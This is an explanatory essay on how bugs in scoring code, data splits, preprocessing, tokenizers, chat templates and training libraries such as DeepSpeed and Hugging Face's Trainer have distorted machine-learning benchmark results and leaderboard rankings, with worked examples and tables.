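The hats mark the generated images. A lower score is better. The network expects images of 299 by 299 pixels, so programs have to shrink larger ones. They should blur each image slightly first, because otherwise fine detail turns into jagged artefacts. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the common FID programs skipped this step.

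They resized one set of real photographs with and without the proper blurring and measured the FID between the two versions. It should have been close to zero, but with the default function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, it was 4.36. Recent methods usually differ by less than 1 on the same face dataset. The effect on StyleGAN2, a well-known image generator, depended on whether both sets of images went through the same function:

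| Resizing of real images | Resizing of generated images | StyleGAN2's FID |
|---|---|---|
| Proper | Proper | 2.98 |
| PyTorch default | PyTorch default | 2.75 |
| Proper | PyTorch default | 7.45 |

If a program processes the real and generated images the same way, most of the error cancels on this dataset. The error matters more when one group publishes ready-made features for the real images and another processes its generated images with different software. Parmar and colleagues also showed that the choice of resizer can change which model looks best. They released a corrected library, but the choice of resizer is not completely settled. *StudioGAN* (2022) agreed that resizing distorts the scores, but found that the right resizer depends on which network extracts the features.

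The language-model version of this problem surfaced in 2023 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. One of its tests was MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. In Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, staff reran several models with three programs, all of which claimed to measure MMLU:

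| Model | Original code | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The original code checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability. HELM has the model write its answer and checks whether it wrote the right letter. The harness from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, compared the probabilities of complete answers, letter and text together. This method lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points, raised GPT-NeoX's by 7, and moved Falcon-40B from third place to first.

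The mistake was to treat results from the three as comparable. Each is a reasonable way to give a multiple-choice test, so it is hard to call any of them wrong. The leaderboard ran EleutherAI's harness, so its users depended on a design decision that most of them had never seen. Volunteers then changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began updating the whole leaderboard. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still criticized developers for reporting scores from non-standard prompts.

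### Right answers marked wrong

The same leaderboard kept having scoring problems. In November 2023, a user reported a fault in its reading test, DROP. The model Mistral 7B had correctly answered "10" and then kept writing, and the scorer marked the whole text instead of the answer. Staff replied in Hugging Face's thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) that this was one of several problems they had found in the DROP scores.

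The largest documented recent case is the Open LLM Leaderboard's mathematics test, which used 1,324 hard problems. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the scorer could fail at any of three steps. It first looked for the answer after a fixed phrase, so it missed a correct answer introduced by "So it's". It then converted the answer into a mathematical expression, but could not read "100%" or most intervals and matrices. Finally, it compared the expression with the answer key, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

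In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models submitted since the previous June. On average, each model gained 4.66 points, equivalent to solving 61 more problems. The gains varied widely because models differ in how they write their answers. DeepSeek's models typically put the answer in a box, a common notation in mathematical typesetting, and the old scorer could not extract boxed answers. Their scores almost tripled, and those of Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. The correction completely reshuffled the top 20 in mathematics. The top four on the overall leaderboard stayed the same, but some models below them rose by 200 places or more.

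This was a test of mathematics, so 1/3 should count as correct where the key has 0.333333. Taking the point away for omitting the requested phrase would be fair in a test of following instructions. Hugging Face has now archived the leaderboard, after evaluating over 11,000 models since 2023.

Rules of this kind are still common. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested scoring by pattern matching, in which a program searches the output for text of a certain form, and found that it substantially lowered the measured performance of a broad set of models. A similar rule can also create a false improvement. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) asked models to write their answer on its own line, but its scorer took the last option mentioned anywhere in the output. A model that gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong therefore lost the point. On one test, this produced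 a false gain of 29.8 points for the fine-tuned model. The researchers believed the result and wrote it up, but later withdrew it.

Many projects now use a second language model as the judge, which removes the need to match exact wording but introduces a new way to misread an answer. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined OpenCompass, a public evaluation harness in which the judge replies "A" for a correct answer and "B" for an incorrect one. In 27 of the 131 configuration files that use such a judge, the prompt also quotes a multiple-choice question with its own options A and B. If the judge answers that question instead of grading the response, the harness records its letter as the grade. Six tasks in EleutherAI's harness have a related flaw, but there a stray letter always counts as "incorrect". Nobody has yet counted the published results that came from these faulty configurations.

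### When the grader doesn't run

Agents are harder to score than models that answer a question and stop, because an agent's final state depends on dozens of actions and the harness has to detect when the agent has finished. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two public leaderboards from their released files, without running any agents.

One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, which includes a test in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models inside both Tool-Calling, software written for this test, and Generalist, software meant for any task. On the 41 tasks that involved the booking database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. But the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and Generalist often sent a last message and quit without triggering the ending. HAL graded 98%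 of Tool-Calling's attempts and 51% of Generalist's, and recorded the ungraded attempts as failures.

When Liu graded the missing attempts by the benchmark's own rule, Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which tied the two systems overall. The correction deserves some caution because most of the gain came from tasks in which the agent only had to look something up, and an agent that does nothing can pass those. On tasks that required changing a booking, Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33. The two systems changed order for only one of the nine models, but 48 of the 351 pairwise comparisons among all 27 runs reversed.

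Liu found two more errors in HAL. Its logging software counted some model calls twice, so the reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. This inflated the apparent cost of some systems but not others, which could change their ranking by cost. The grader also recorded its own actions as the agent's in 68% of 2,334 public records, so a model trained on those records would be trained partly on the grader's behaviour.

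On the other leaderboard, τ²-bench, regrading old results could produce wrong scores. The regrading command identified one type of test by looking for a particular agent's name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the test without the tools it needed. It printed warnings but still returned scores that were 59 to 82 points too low.

HAL's maintainers reproduced all three of their errors within five weeks and added notices to the site. As of 3 November 2026, the scores were unchanged and the maintainers of τ²-bench had not replied.

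The coding benchmark SWE-bench gives an agent a real software bug to repair and then runs the project's tests. A parser of about 23 lines per project reads the test log to determine which tests passed. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the parser misread logs in which one test's output ran over two lines, and in one case recorded the phrase "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. After correcting the parser, they found 64 wrong repairs that had counted as successes in one version of the benchmark and 79 in another. They also found errors in the lists of required tests for more than half of the problems in each version. Their corrections, combined with extra tests they had written, changed the ranking of 40.9% of entries on one leaderboard and 24.4% on the other.

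### Plausible scores, missing versions and copied code

Very few of these errors produced a score that looked impossible, and several came to light only when people compared two measurements of the same thing. Users compared LLaMA's MMLU score with the one in Meta's paper, and Hugging Face's staff grew suspicious because Qwen's mathematics scores were far below the ones its developers reported. In image captioning, nearly everyone used the same package, so there was seldom a second score to compare. If the wrong constant dates from the package's early use around 2015, it lasted about eight years before Grusky published the finding.

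A second measurement helps only if people know which program produced the first. Two-thirds of the ROUGE papers did not name their package. After the mathematics correction, a user who could not reproduce a leaderboard's published number was still asking, in a forum post titled *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, which exact version of EleutherAI's harness the leaderboard used. Leaderboards make the program harder to identify by listing scores from different months in one column, although the grading code may have changed in between.

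When researchers copy code, its errors spread to uses its developers never intended. Grusky's search counted a mention of any of six projects as use of the Microsoft package, because researchers had built the package's code into tools for captioning, translation and question generation. Some projects had pasted ROUGE code into their files. Correcting the original doesn't fix a pasted copy, and a list of installed packages doesn't show that the copy exists.

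If everyone uses one standard program, their scores are easier to compare, but an error in it can affect many experiments, and there are no disagreements between programs to reveal it. Sharing a program has worked well in parsing, the task of analysing a sentence's grammar. Post notes that parsing researchers have compared scores safely for decades because they share one scoring program and one file of settings. HAL's developers built it partly to eliminate the bugs that arise when every team writes its own harness. Its cost column gave the field a common standard for agent costs, but the column was wrong for more than half of the runs that Liu checked.

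## What happens when preprocessing, data splits or tokenizers are wrong?

Preprocessing, data splits and tokenizers come earlier in an experiment than scoring, and many errors in them change what the model learns. Fixing those errors usually requires a new training run, and for a tokenizer it can mean training a language model from scratch. A scoring error, by contrast, does not change the model, so Hugging Face could correct the mathematics scores of 3,751 models without retraining any of them.

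### Preprocessing before the split

Many preprocessing steps calculate something from the data before changing it. Scaling, one of the simplest, subtracts a column's average from every value and usually divides by the standard deviation, so that columns with large numbers don't dominate the others. Suppose three training examples have the values 10, 20 and 30, and the one test example has the value 60. If the researcher splits the data first, the program subtracts the training average, 20. If she scales first, it subtracts the average of all four values, 30, so the test value has influenced the training data. This leakage is mild, because every value shifts by the same ten units and the program never uses the answers the model has to predict.

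A feature is one column of the data, such as a patient's age or the activity of one gene. Feature selection uses the answers to choose the columns that best predict them. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular Python library, shows how this can go wrong, using 200 examples with 10,000 columns of random numbers and random yes-or-no answers. The columns have no real relationship to the answers, so a sound test should give an accuracy of about 50%. Selecting the 25 best columns from all 200 examples and then splitting the examples into training and test sets gives 76%, while splitting first and selecting from the training examples alone gives 50%.

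The extra 26 points come from coincidences. With 200 examples, the correlation between a random column and the answers is typically about $1/\sqrt{200}\approx 0.07$, but the best 25 of 10,000 columns will have correlations stronger than about 0.21. If the test examples helped to choose those columns, the coincidences hold in the test examples too, so the model seems to predict their answers. The coincidences don't carry over to the test examples if only the training examples were used to choose the columns.

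The correct and incorrect programs contain the same steps in a different order. Neither crashes, and 76% is a believable score. Researchers can avoid the mistake by using scikit-learn's "pipeline", which combines the steps and fits them only on the training data.

### How much leakage raises scores

Two 2026 benchmarks compared leaky and clean versions of the same procedure. Both measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used 2,047 tabular datasets. Fitting scaling and similar steps on all the data, the kind of leakage textbooks give most attention to, mattered least, changing the AUC by at most 0.005. Leaky feature selection made almost no difference on typical datasets, but added 0.018 on average where there was more than one feature for every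 ten examples. Trying several model configurations and reporting the one with the best test score added 0.040, and raised the score on 92% of datasets.

Sharma's *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a smaller study with eight datasets and three types of model, also found no real effect from scaling. Leaky feature selection added 0.019, which is close to Roth's figure for datasets with many features. This is expected, because Sharma added at least 150 noise columns to each dataset. The largest effect, 0.024, came from target encoding, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average answer for that category. If a postcode has only two examples, each example's own answer makes up about half of that average. In a separate test, the false gain was 0.059 with about two examples per category and 0.006 with fifty.

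Leakage can also inflate some models' scores more than others'. In Sharma's study, leaky feature selection added about 0.025 to the score of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but only 0.007 to that of random forests, which combine many decision trees. A comparison of the two would therefore be skewed by almost 0.02 in favor of logistic regression. Both studies cover data in tables and mostly older types of model, so their figures may not hold for language models.

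### Leakage across the sciences

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects 22 reviews from 17 fields in which researchers looked for errors in their own fields. Together, the reviews identified 294 papers affected by leakage. The paper describes eight types of leakage, including having no test set, selecting features on all the data, and using information that would not be available in practice. In one example of the last type, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it.

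Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running list on a Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. In May 2024 it covered 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. Nearly a quarter of the papers come from a single review of legal research, which found problems in 156 of 171. The totals depend on how strict the count is. Their preprint (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) reported 329 affected papers, including all 62 in one radiology review, but the later list includes only 16 of those 62.

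AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the true number is far higher, because reviewers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the papers they sample. Most reviewers also read only the papers and not the code. But researchers may be more likely to review a field that they already distrust, so the list can't show what share of all papers is affected. Random samples give a better estimate. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) drew 101 papers at random from one field and found that 24 had not tested their models on unseen data and another 7 didn't make clear whether they had.

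In most of these papers, researchers made the same mistake separately in their own scripts rather than sharing a faulty component, so the count mainly measures how common the mistake is. One of Kapoor and Narayanan's own case studies does involve a shared component. They examined 12 papers that predicted civil wars and had released complete code and data. Four of the papers claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, and those were the four with leakage. In one of them, the researchers had filled in missing values (imputation) using the training and test data together. Two others reused an imputed dataset that was unsuitable for the same reason. An imputed file looks like any other complete table, so a later user can't tell from the numbers which ones came from test data.

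After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but it raised the complex models' scores more because they had more capacity to fit the leaked information. The main conclusion of all four papers, published in leading political-science journals, depended on this difference.

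Kapoor and Narayanan could correct these results because they had the original data and could retrain the models quickly. Later papers that relied on the results are harder to correct. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations by the time anyone found leakage in it, about three years later.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

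A split can leak test data into training even if every preprocessing step is correct. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the most heavily used datasets in image recognition, each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The images come from a collection gathered automatically from the web using search engines. The same photograph often appears on several websites with a different crop or colour balance, and a check for identical files doesn't catch these copies.

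Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a neural network to represent each image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as a list of numbers, and used it to find the most similar training image for every test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 different-looking pairs in a row. The training set contained duplicates of 286 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100. When duplicates within the test set are also counted, 3.25% of CIFAR-10 test images and about 10% of CIFAR-100 test images are affected.

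Models had clearly memorised them. A well-known network called ResNet-110 misclassified 26.1% of all CIFAR-100 test images but only 2.9% of those with a duplicate in training. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the original collection, then tested six types of network on both versions. The table gives their error rates in percent:

| Model | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, cleaned | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, cleaned |
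|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91 | 6.43 | 27.82 | 31.34 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26 | 5.77 | 26.05 | 29.24 |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89 | 4.25 | 18.95 | 21.48 |
| DenseNet | 3.90 | 4.20 | 18.62 | 21.02 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56 | 3.95 | 18.38 | 20.84 |
| PyramidNet | 3.58 | 4.00 | 17.05 | 19.38 |

Without the duplicates, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the six models hardly changed. WRN and DenseNet swapped places on CIFAR-10, but they had been only 0.01 points apart, a difference of one test image. The duplicates had made every model look better than it was, and about ten years of published scores were too high, but the scores were still a good guide for choosing between these six models.

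That reassurance covers only published models, and all six are large enough to memorise the whole training set. Barz and Denzler suggest that the duplicates may have kept smaller, more efficient models from being published, because a model that can't memorise doesn't benefit from them. Sharma's study provides some support for this. Copying a fifth of the test examples into the training data raised the AUC of random forests by 0.026 but that of logistic regression by only 0.007.

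Duplicates sometimes matter less than this. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which trained an image model on a collection called JFT-300M, reports that removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed the results. How much a duplicate helps probably depends on how often the model sees it in training and whether the model would have recognised the image anyway.

### Should everyone use the same split?

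Standard splits make scores comparable, because a difference between two papers' scores can't come from one team having drawn easier test examples. A fixed split also leaves researchers fewer choices to get wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan found fields where leakage was common despite shared datasets, often because nobody had fixed the split or the metric. They recommend agreed training data and a secret test set held by a third party.

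A standard split is also a shared component, so its peculiarities affect every experiment that uses it. In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) tested nine part-of-speech taggers (programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on) published between 2000 and 2018, whose developers had each claimed the best score so far on the same standard split. They reproduced the results on that split, but some of the rankings did not hold up reliably when they divided the same data at random. They therefore recommend random splits.

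Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argue that random splits are not a sufficient test of a model. If a collection of articles comes from one newspaper, for example, the training and test sets will share any bias in the collection however it is split. They tested models for seven language tasks on random splits and on new text of a similar kind. In one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the model made about 80% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on text from other books.

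The choice could also reverse a ranking. Søgaard and colleagues tested a part-of-speech tagger with and without one of its layers. The scores below are again the share of a random guesser's errors that the tagger removed:

| Version | Random splits | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| With the layer | 0.962 | 0.927 |
| Without the layer | 0.952 | 0.930 |

The layer helps on random splits and slightly hurts on new articles. Søgaard and colleagues defend this test even though the tagger learned from the *Wall Street Journal* and the new articles came from Xinhua, a Chinese news agency. They argue that anyone who uses a tagger would expect it to work on another newspaper. They would prefer benchmarks with several independent test sets or, if those aren't available, deliberately hard splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. As a compromise, Szymański and Gorman (2020)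 propose comparing models by repeated splits across several datasets and estimating the probability that one is really better.

Standard and random splits serve partly different purposes. A standard split lets researchers compare a new score with a published one, while random splits show whether the result depended on which examples happened to be in the test set. Neither can reveal a fault in the whole collection. That requires new data, which costs money to collect and label.

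A random split is sometimes wrong. If a dataset contains several images of each patient, dividing the images at random puts the same patients in both the training and test sets, so the score is a poor measure of performance on new patients. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of tissue images with this fault. A random split of dated data causes a similar problem, because the model trains on examples from later than some of those it is tested on. Roth estimated that this added 0.023 to the AUC on average across 14 datasets with genuine dates.

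### Why a tokenizer is hard to change

A tokenizer produces units called tokens, each with an identification number. For each number, the model has learned an embedding, a list of values that represents the token inside the network. Developers usually choose the tokens by byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches the size they want.

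The tokenizer is built before the main training. If someone later changed it so that the number for "cat" meant "tax", the model would still look up the embedding for "cat" whenever it read "tax". People who fine-tune a model therefore nearly always keep its tokenizer, so the fine-tuned models inherit any flaw in it.

The best-measured example is how tokenizers split numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, have a token for every number of up to three digits, and their tokenizer cuts longer numbers into threes from the left. The number 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, whereas a person would write 1,234,567. To add 765432, which becomes 765 and 432, the model has to combine groups that don't line up, because 456 is a number of tens and 432 is a number of ones.

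Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, added commas to the numbers in addition problems, which forces the tokenizer to group digits from the right. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Most of the mistakes on plain numbers therefore came from how the digits were grouped, not from an inability to add. Anyone who tested GPT-3.5 on plain numbers would have underestimated it, and a comparison with the early LLaMA models, which read one digit at a time, would have been unfair to it. If two prompting methods had been tested on GPT-3.5 alone, both would have scored lower because of the grouping.

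These models are several generations old, and their scores don't indicate how well current models perform. The review *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls number tokenization a "persistent bottleneck", but the work it cites on this point dates from 2023 and 2024.

### Tokens that training missed

Developers often borrow a tokenizer built from different text. Its vocabulary may include tokens that hardly ever occur in their training data, so the model never learns useful embeddings for them. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) reports such under-trained tokens in every model tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Models that combined a large borrowed tokenizer with different training data were among the worst affected.

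Under-trained tokens can make a model less efficient and may help users get around its safety restrictions. They probably have little effect on most benchmark averages because they are so rare in ordinary text, which also makes benchmarks a poor way to find them. *Fishing for Magikarp* recommends looking for them after a small trial run, before the expensive training begins.

A trial on a small model doesn't always reveal a flaw that will disrupt a larger one. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two language models, XS.2 and the larger M.1, whose developers reserved special tokens for marking the parts of a conversation. The embeddings of these tokens kept their random starting values throughout the first stage of training. This caused no serious trouble in the smaller model when the tokens came into use. In the larger one, the mismatch with the ordinary embeddings made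 training unstable, and some parts of the network stopped contributing. The developers fixed this by setting each special token's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the ordinary tokens that spell its name, then training only the network's input and output layers for 100 steps. The repair took little compute, and the instability made the problem easy to notice.

### Chat templates

Errors in how special tokens are used at test time are harder to notice. A chat template is a short program, usually distributed with the tokenizer, that wraps each message in special tokens showing who is speaking and where a reply ends. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), which describes a way to train a student model on its own outputs as scored by a teacher model, notes that the templates of its three model families differ substantially, including in how they mark the end of a reply. A harness that used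 one family's template for all three would give the other two a format they had not seen in training. The flaw would affect only those two families, and the scores would probably still look reasonable.

A comparison between models can be uneven even when each model gets its correct template. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints the templates for the two model families it evaluates. The Dream-7B template adds an instruction that the model is a helpful assistant, and the LLaDA-8B template adds nothing, so the same question reaches the two models as different prompts. The paper discloses this difference, which most readers probably would not have thought to ask about, and there is no evidence that it affected the results.

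*Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions could still understand words cut into unusual tokens, for instance letter by letter. To find out why, the paper compared versions of a model trained in different ways, and the template made a large difference. The model's replies to such text scored 0.786 for spelling with the ordinary template, but with no template the score fell to 0.07 and the replies were incoherent. A plain layout with the words "Question" and "Answer" worked well, so the model needed a clear boundary between the two speakers but not any particular symbols. The plain layout was used in both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model loses when the two don't match. Because the models tolerate odd tokens, a tokenizer that cuts words wrongly may do too little damage for anyone to notice.

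### What repair costs

The cost of a repair depends mostly on whether the flaw affected the model or only the test:

| Flaw | Least work that repairs the result |
|---|---|
| Duplicates between training and test sets | Score the saved models on a cleaned test set |
| Wrong chat template in testing | Run the models again, then score the new answers |
| Leaky imputation or feature selection | Preprocess the data again and retrain the models |
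| Wrong chat template in fine-tuning | Fine-tune again from the parent model |
| Tokenizer that groups digits badly | Train a new language model, or reformat the input |

Rescoring old models is easy only if someone saved them. Barz and Denzler left the CIFAR training images unchanged, so old models could have been tested on the cleaned images without retraining. But they couldn't find saved CIFAR models for any of the six networks and had to train them all themselves. Retraining requires the original code, and only 19 of the 101 papers that Destefanis and colleagues audited linked to it.

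Developers will usually leave a tokenizer flaw in place and work around it, as Singh and Strouse did with commas. Over time, other software comes to depend on the flaw. *IGC* (2025) describes a calculator built into Llama 3.1 8B, whose tokenizer also groups digits in threes from the left. The researchers designed the calculator to read numbers in that form, and a version that read them from the right often failed to learn at all. If a later Llama model grouped digits from the right, its arithmetic might improve, but the calculator would need a new design.

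## How does a flaw in training code produce a false baseline?

Researchers often train a baseline with standard software and a new method with their own code. A bug in the standard software then lowers only the baseline's score. In April 2026, Alexis Limozin of the ETH AI Center in Zurich and his co-authors reported that this had happened in several papers claiming that new methods for training language models to reason beat the usual recipe. After the team fixed two bugs, the usual recipe scored higher on mathematics tests than all five new methods they compared it with.

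### The usual recipe and its rivals

The usual recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on worked solutions. In this case there were about 46,000 of them, written by an older reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation defines for fine-tuning as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

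Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the solution, and $p$ is the model's probability for that token given the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model assigns the worked solution a higher probability.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own attempts at each problem (eight in Limozin's experiments), a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A model learns almost nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, which is a good reason to fine-tune first.

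Mixed-policy methods merge the two stages ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained). For example, LUFFY mixes one expert solution with seven of the model's own attempts at each problem, and ReLIFT switches to fine-tuning for problems the model can't solve. The argument for these methods depends on whether they outperform the two-stage recipe.

Both stages change the model in small steps. For each step, the program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that show how to change each of the model's weights to reduce the loss. A batch of 64 long solutions may not fit in a graphics processor's memory, so the program can process the batch in smaller pieces called micro-batches, add up their gradients, and update the model once at the end. This is called gradient accumulation, and according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*,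 it produces the same update as one large batch.

### Missing micro-batches

The optimizer is the part of a training program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. It stores extra numbers for every weight, which takes a lot of memory, so DeepSpeed lets users move this storage from the graphics processor to the computer's ordinary memory, which is called CPU offloading. DeepSpeed should then copy the first micro-batch's gradient into ordinary memory and add each later one to it. Because of the bug, it failed to store the later additions.

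An invented example with four micro-batches shows what this does to a single weight:

| Micro-batch | Its gradient | Correct running total | Faulty running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 | −4 | −5 | +2 |
| 4 | +1 | −4 | +3 |

The faulty code would move this weight in the wrong direction. Real micro-batches probably agree more than these do, so most updates would have been imprecise rather than backwards.

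The table follows the team's description, in which DeepSpeed dropped the intermediate micro-batches. Limozin's own note on the repair, DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, says instead that everything after the first micro-batch was "effectively dropped". By that account, the final total would be +2, which also has the wrong sign.

The gradients were also too small, but this alone may have done little harm. AdamW, the optimizer Limozin's team used, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so halving every gradient barely changes the update. The missing examples probably mattered more. If a program splits 64 examples into eight micro-batches and uses only the first and last, 48 examples have no effect on the update. The computer still processes all 64, so training takes as long as usual, and the model still improves.

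Limozin demonstrated the bug by running the same fine-tuning four ways: with offloading and the bug, with offloading and his fix, without offloading, and in verl, a separate training program with a different optimizer implementation. The fixed version matched the two runs that didn't use offloading. The version with the bug gave much smaller gradients.

The bug came from an earlier attempt to fix gradient accumulation, DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, roughly a year or more before Limozin's repair. According to the note on that change, the old code numbered four micro-batches 1, 2, 3, 4 during the first update and 0, 1, 2, 3 during later ones, and copied gradients at the wrong moments. The change made the numbering consistent and altered the rule for copying, but under the new rule only gradients from micro-batch 0 reached ordinary memory. Someone pointed out the fault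 in a comment on the change, but it stayed in the code.

TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, three popular programs for fine-tuning language models, can all use DeepSpeed's optimizer, so they inherited the bug without any mistake in their own code. The bug occurred only when users combined gradient accumulation with offloading in certain DeepSpeed modes, so fewer people were affected than DeepSpeed's popularity would suggest.

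Limozin's repair left a related fault in the same code. Some programs set the number of accumulation steps to one but still compute several gradients before each update. When these programs used offloading, DeepSpeed kept only the last gradient. Sung Hyun Cho fixed this in DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*. Cho trained a small network with and without offloading. Before the fix, some weights differed by 0.002, about twice the learning rate (which controls the size of each update). After the fix, the largest difference was under 0.00000001. Cho also added automatic tests, including one that checks that Limozin's repair still works.

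### An average of averages

OpenRLHF also had its own bug in how it averaged the loss. It closely resembles an older, easier-to-follow error that Hugging Face fixed in October 2024 in the Trainer, its general program for training models.

The loss for a batch should be the total loss of all its tokens divided by the number of tokens. The old Trainer took the average within each micro-batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose there are $G$ micro-batches, and micro-batch $i$ has $n_i$ tokens with a total loss of $S_i$. The two calculations are

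$$\text{correct loss}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i n_i}\qquad\qquad\text{faulty loss}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

Here is an invented example with one short and one long micro-batch:

| Micro-batch | Tokens | Total loss | Average loss | Correct weight per token | Faulty weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 1/100 | 1/20 |
| Long | 90 | 90 | 1.0 | 1/100 | 1/180 |

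The correct loss is 110/100, or 1.1, and the faulty loss is the average of 2.0 and 1.0, or 1.5. In the faulty loss, each token in the short micro-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. The two formulas give the same result when the micro-batches have the same number of tokens, so a test using examples of equal length would not have caught the error.

Daniel and Michael Han (2024) publicised the problem in *Bugs in LLM Training*. They kept the batch at 16 examples, split it in different ways, and found that training with more accumulation steps gave a higher loss. The loss curves matched once they stopped dividing by the number of tokens in each micro-batch, which counts against the popular theory that rounding errors caused the difference. They also offered a proof that faulty accumulation always raises the loss, but it assumes that every text has the same total loss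 whatever its length, which isn't true in general. For example, if the long micro-batch in the table had an average loss of 3.0, the faulty loss would be 2.5, lower than the correct loss of 2.9.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) came out a day after the Hans' report and announced a fix within 24 hours. Each model had its own loss code, so the developers corrected the most popular models first and planned to ask volunteers to help with the rest. The Trainer now counts the tokens in all the micro-batches before dividing the loss. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a researcher who writes her own loss function still has to make it accept that count.

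The error had been around for years. The Hans say that someone named Zhaofeng discovered it in 2021 and that Benjamin Marie rediscovered it the week before their report. In an undated PyTorch forum thread, *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user worked out the same problem using two sequences of 7 and 10 tokens.

A user who turned on accumulation to save memory also changed what the model learned, probably without knowing it. The old Trainer gave every example equal weight only if each micro-batch held exactly one. Otherwise, an example's weight depended on the lengths of the others in its micro-batch. In the Hacker News thread on *Bugs in LLM Training*, a user called xcodevn described the old behaviour as "a feature, not a bug", because it gave every example equal weight, whereas the fix gives every token equal weight. Equal weight per example is a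 legitimate choice, and researchers still disagree about the right weighting in reinforcement learning. But Daniel Han replied that ordinary full-batch training weights all tokens equally, so turning on accumulation changed the weighting.

It isn't clear how much harm the Trainer's error did. The Hans compared losses and trained weights, not test scores. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), by one of the Trainer's developers, compares a small model trained on batches of eight with the same model trained on pairs of micro-batches of four. The two loss curves were close but not identical, and after the fix they agreed to about five decimal places. If a researcher used the same Trainer settings for the baseline and the new method, the error probably affected both.

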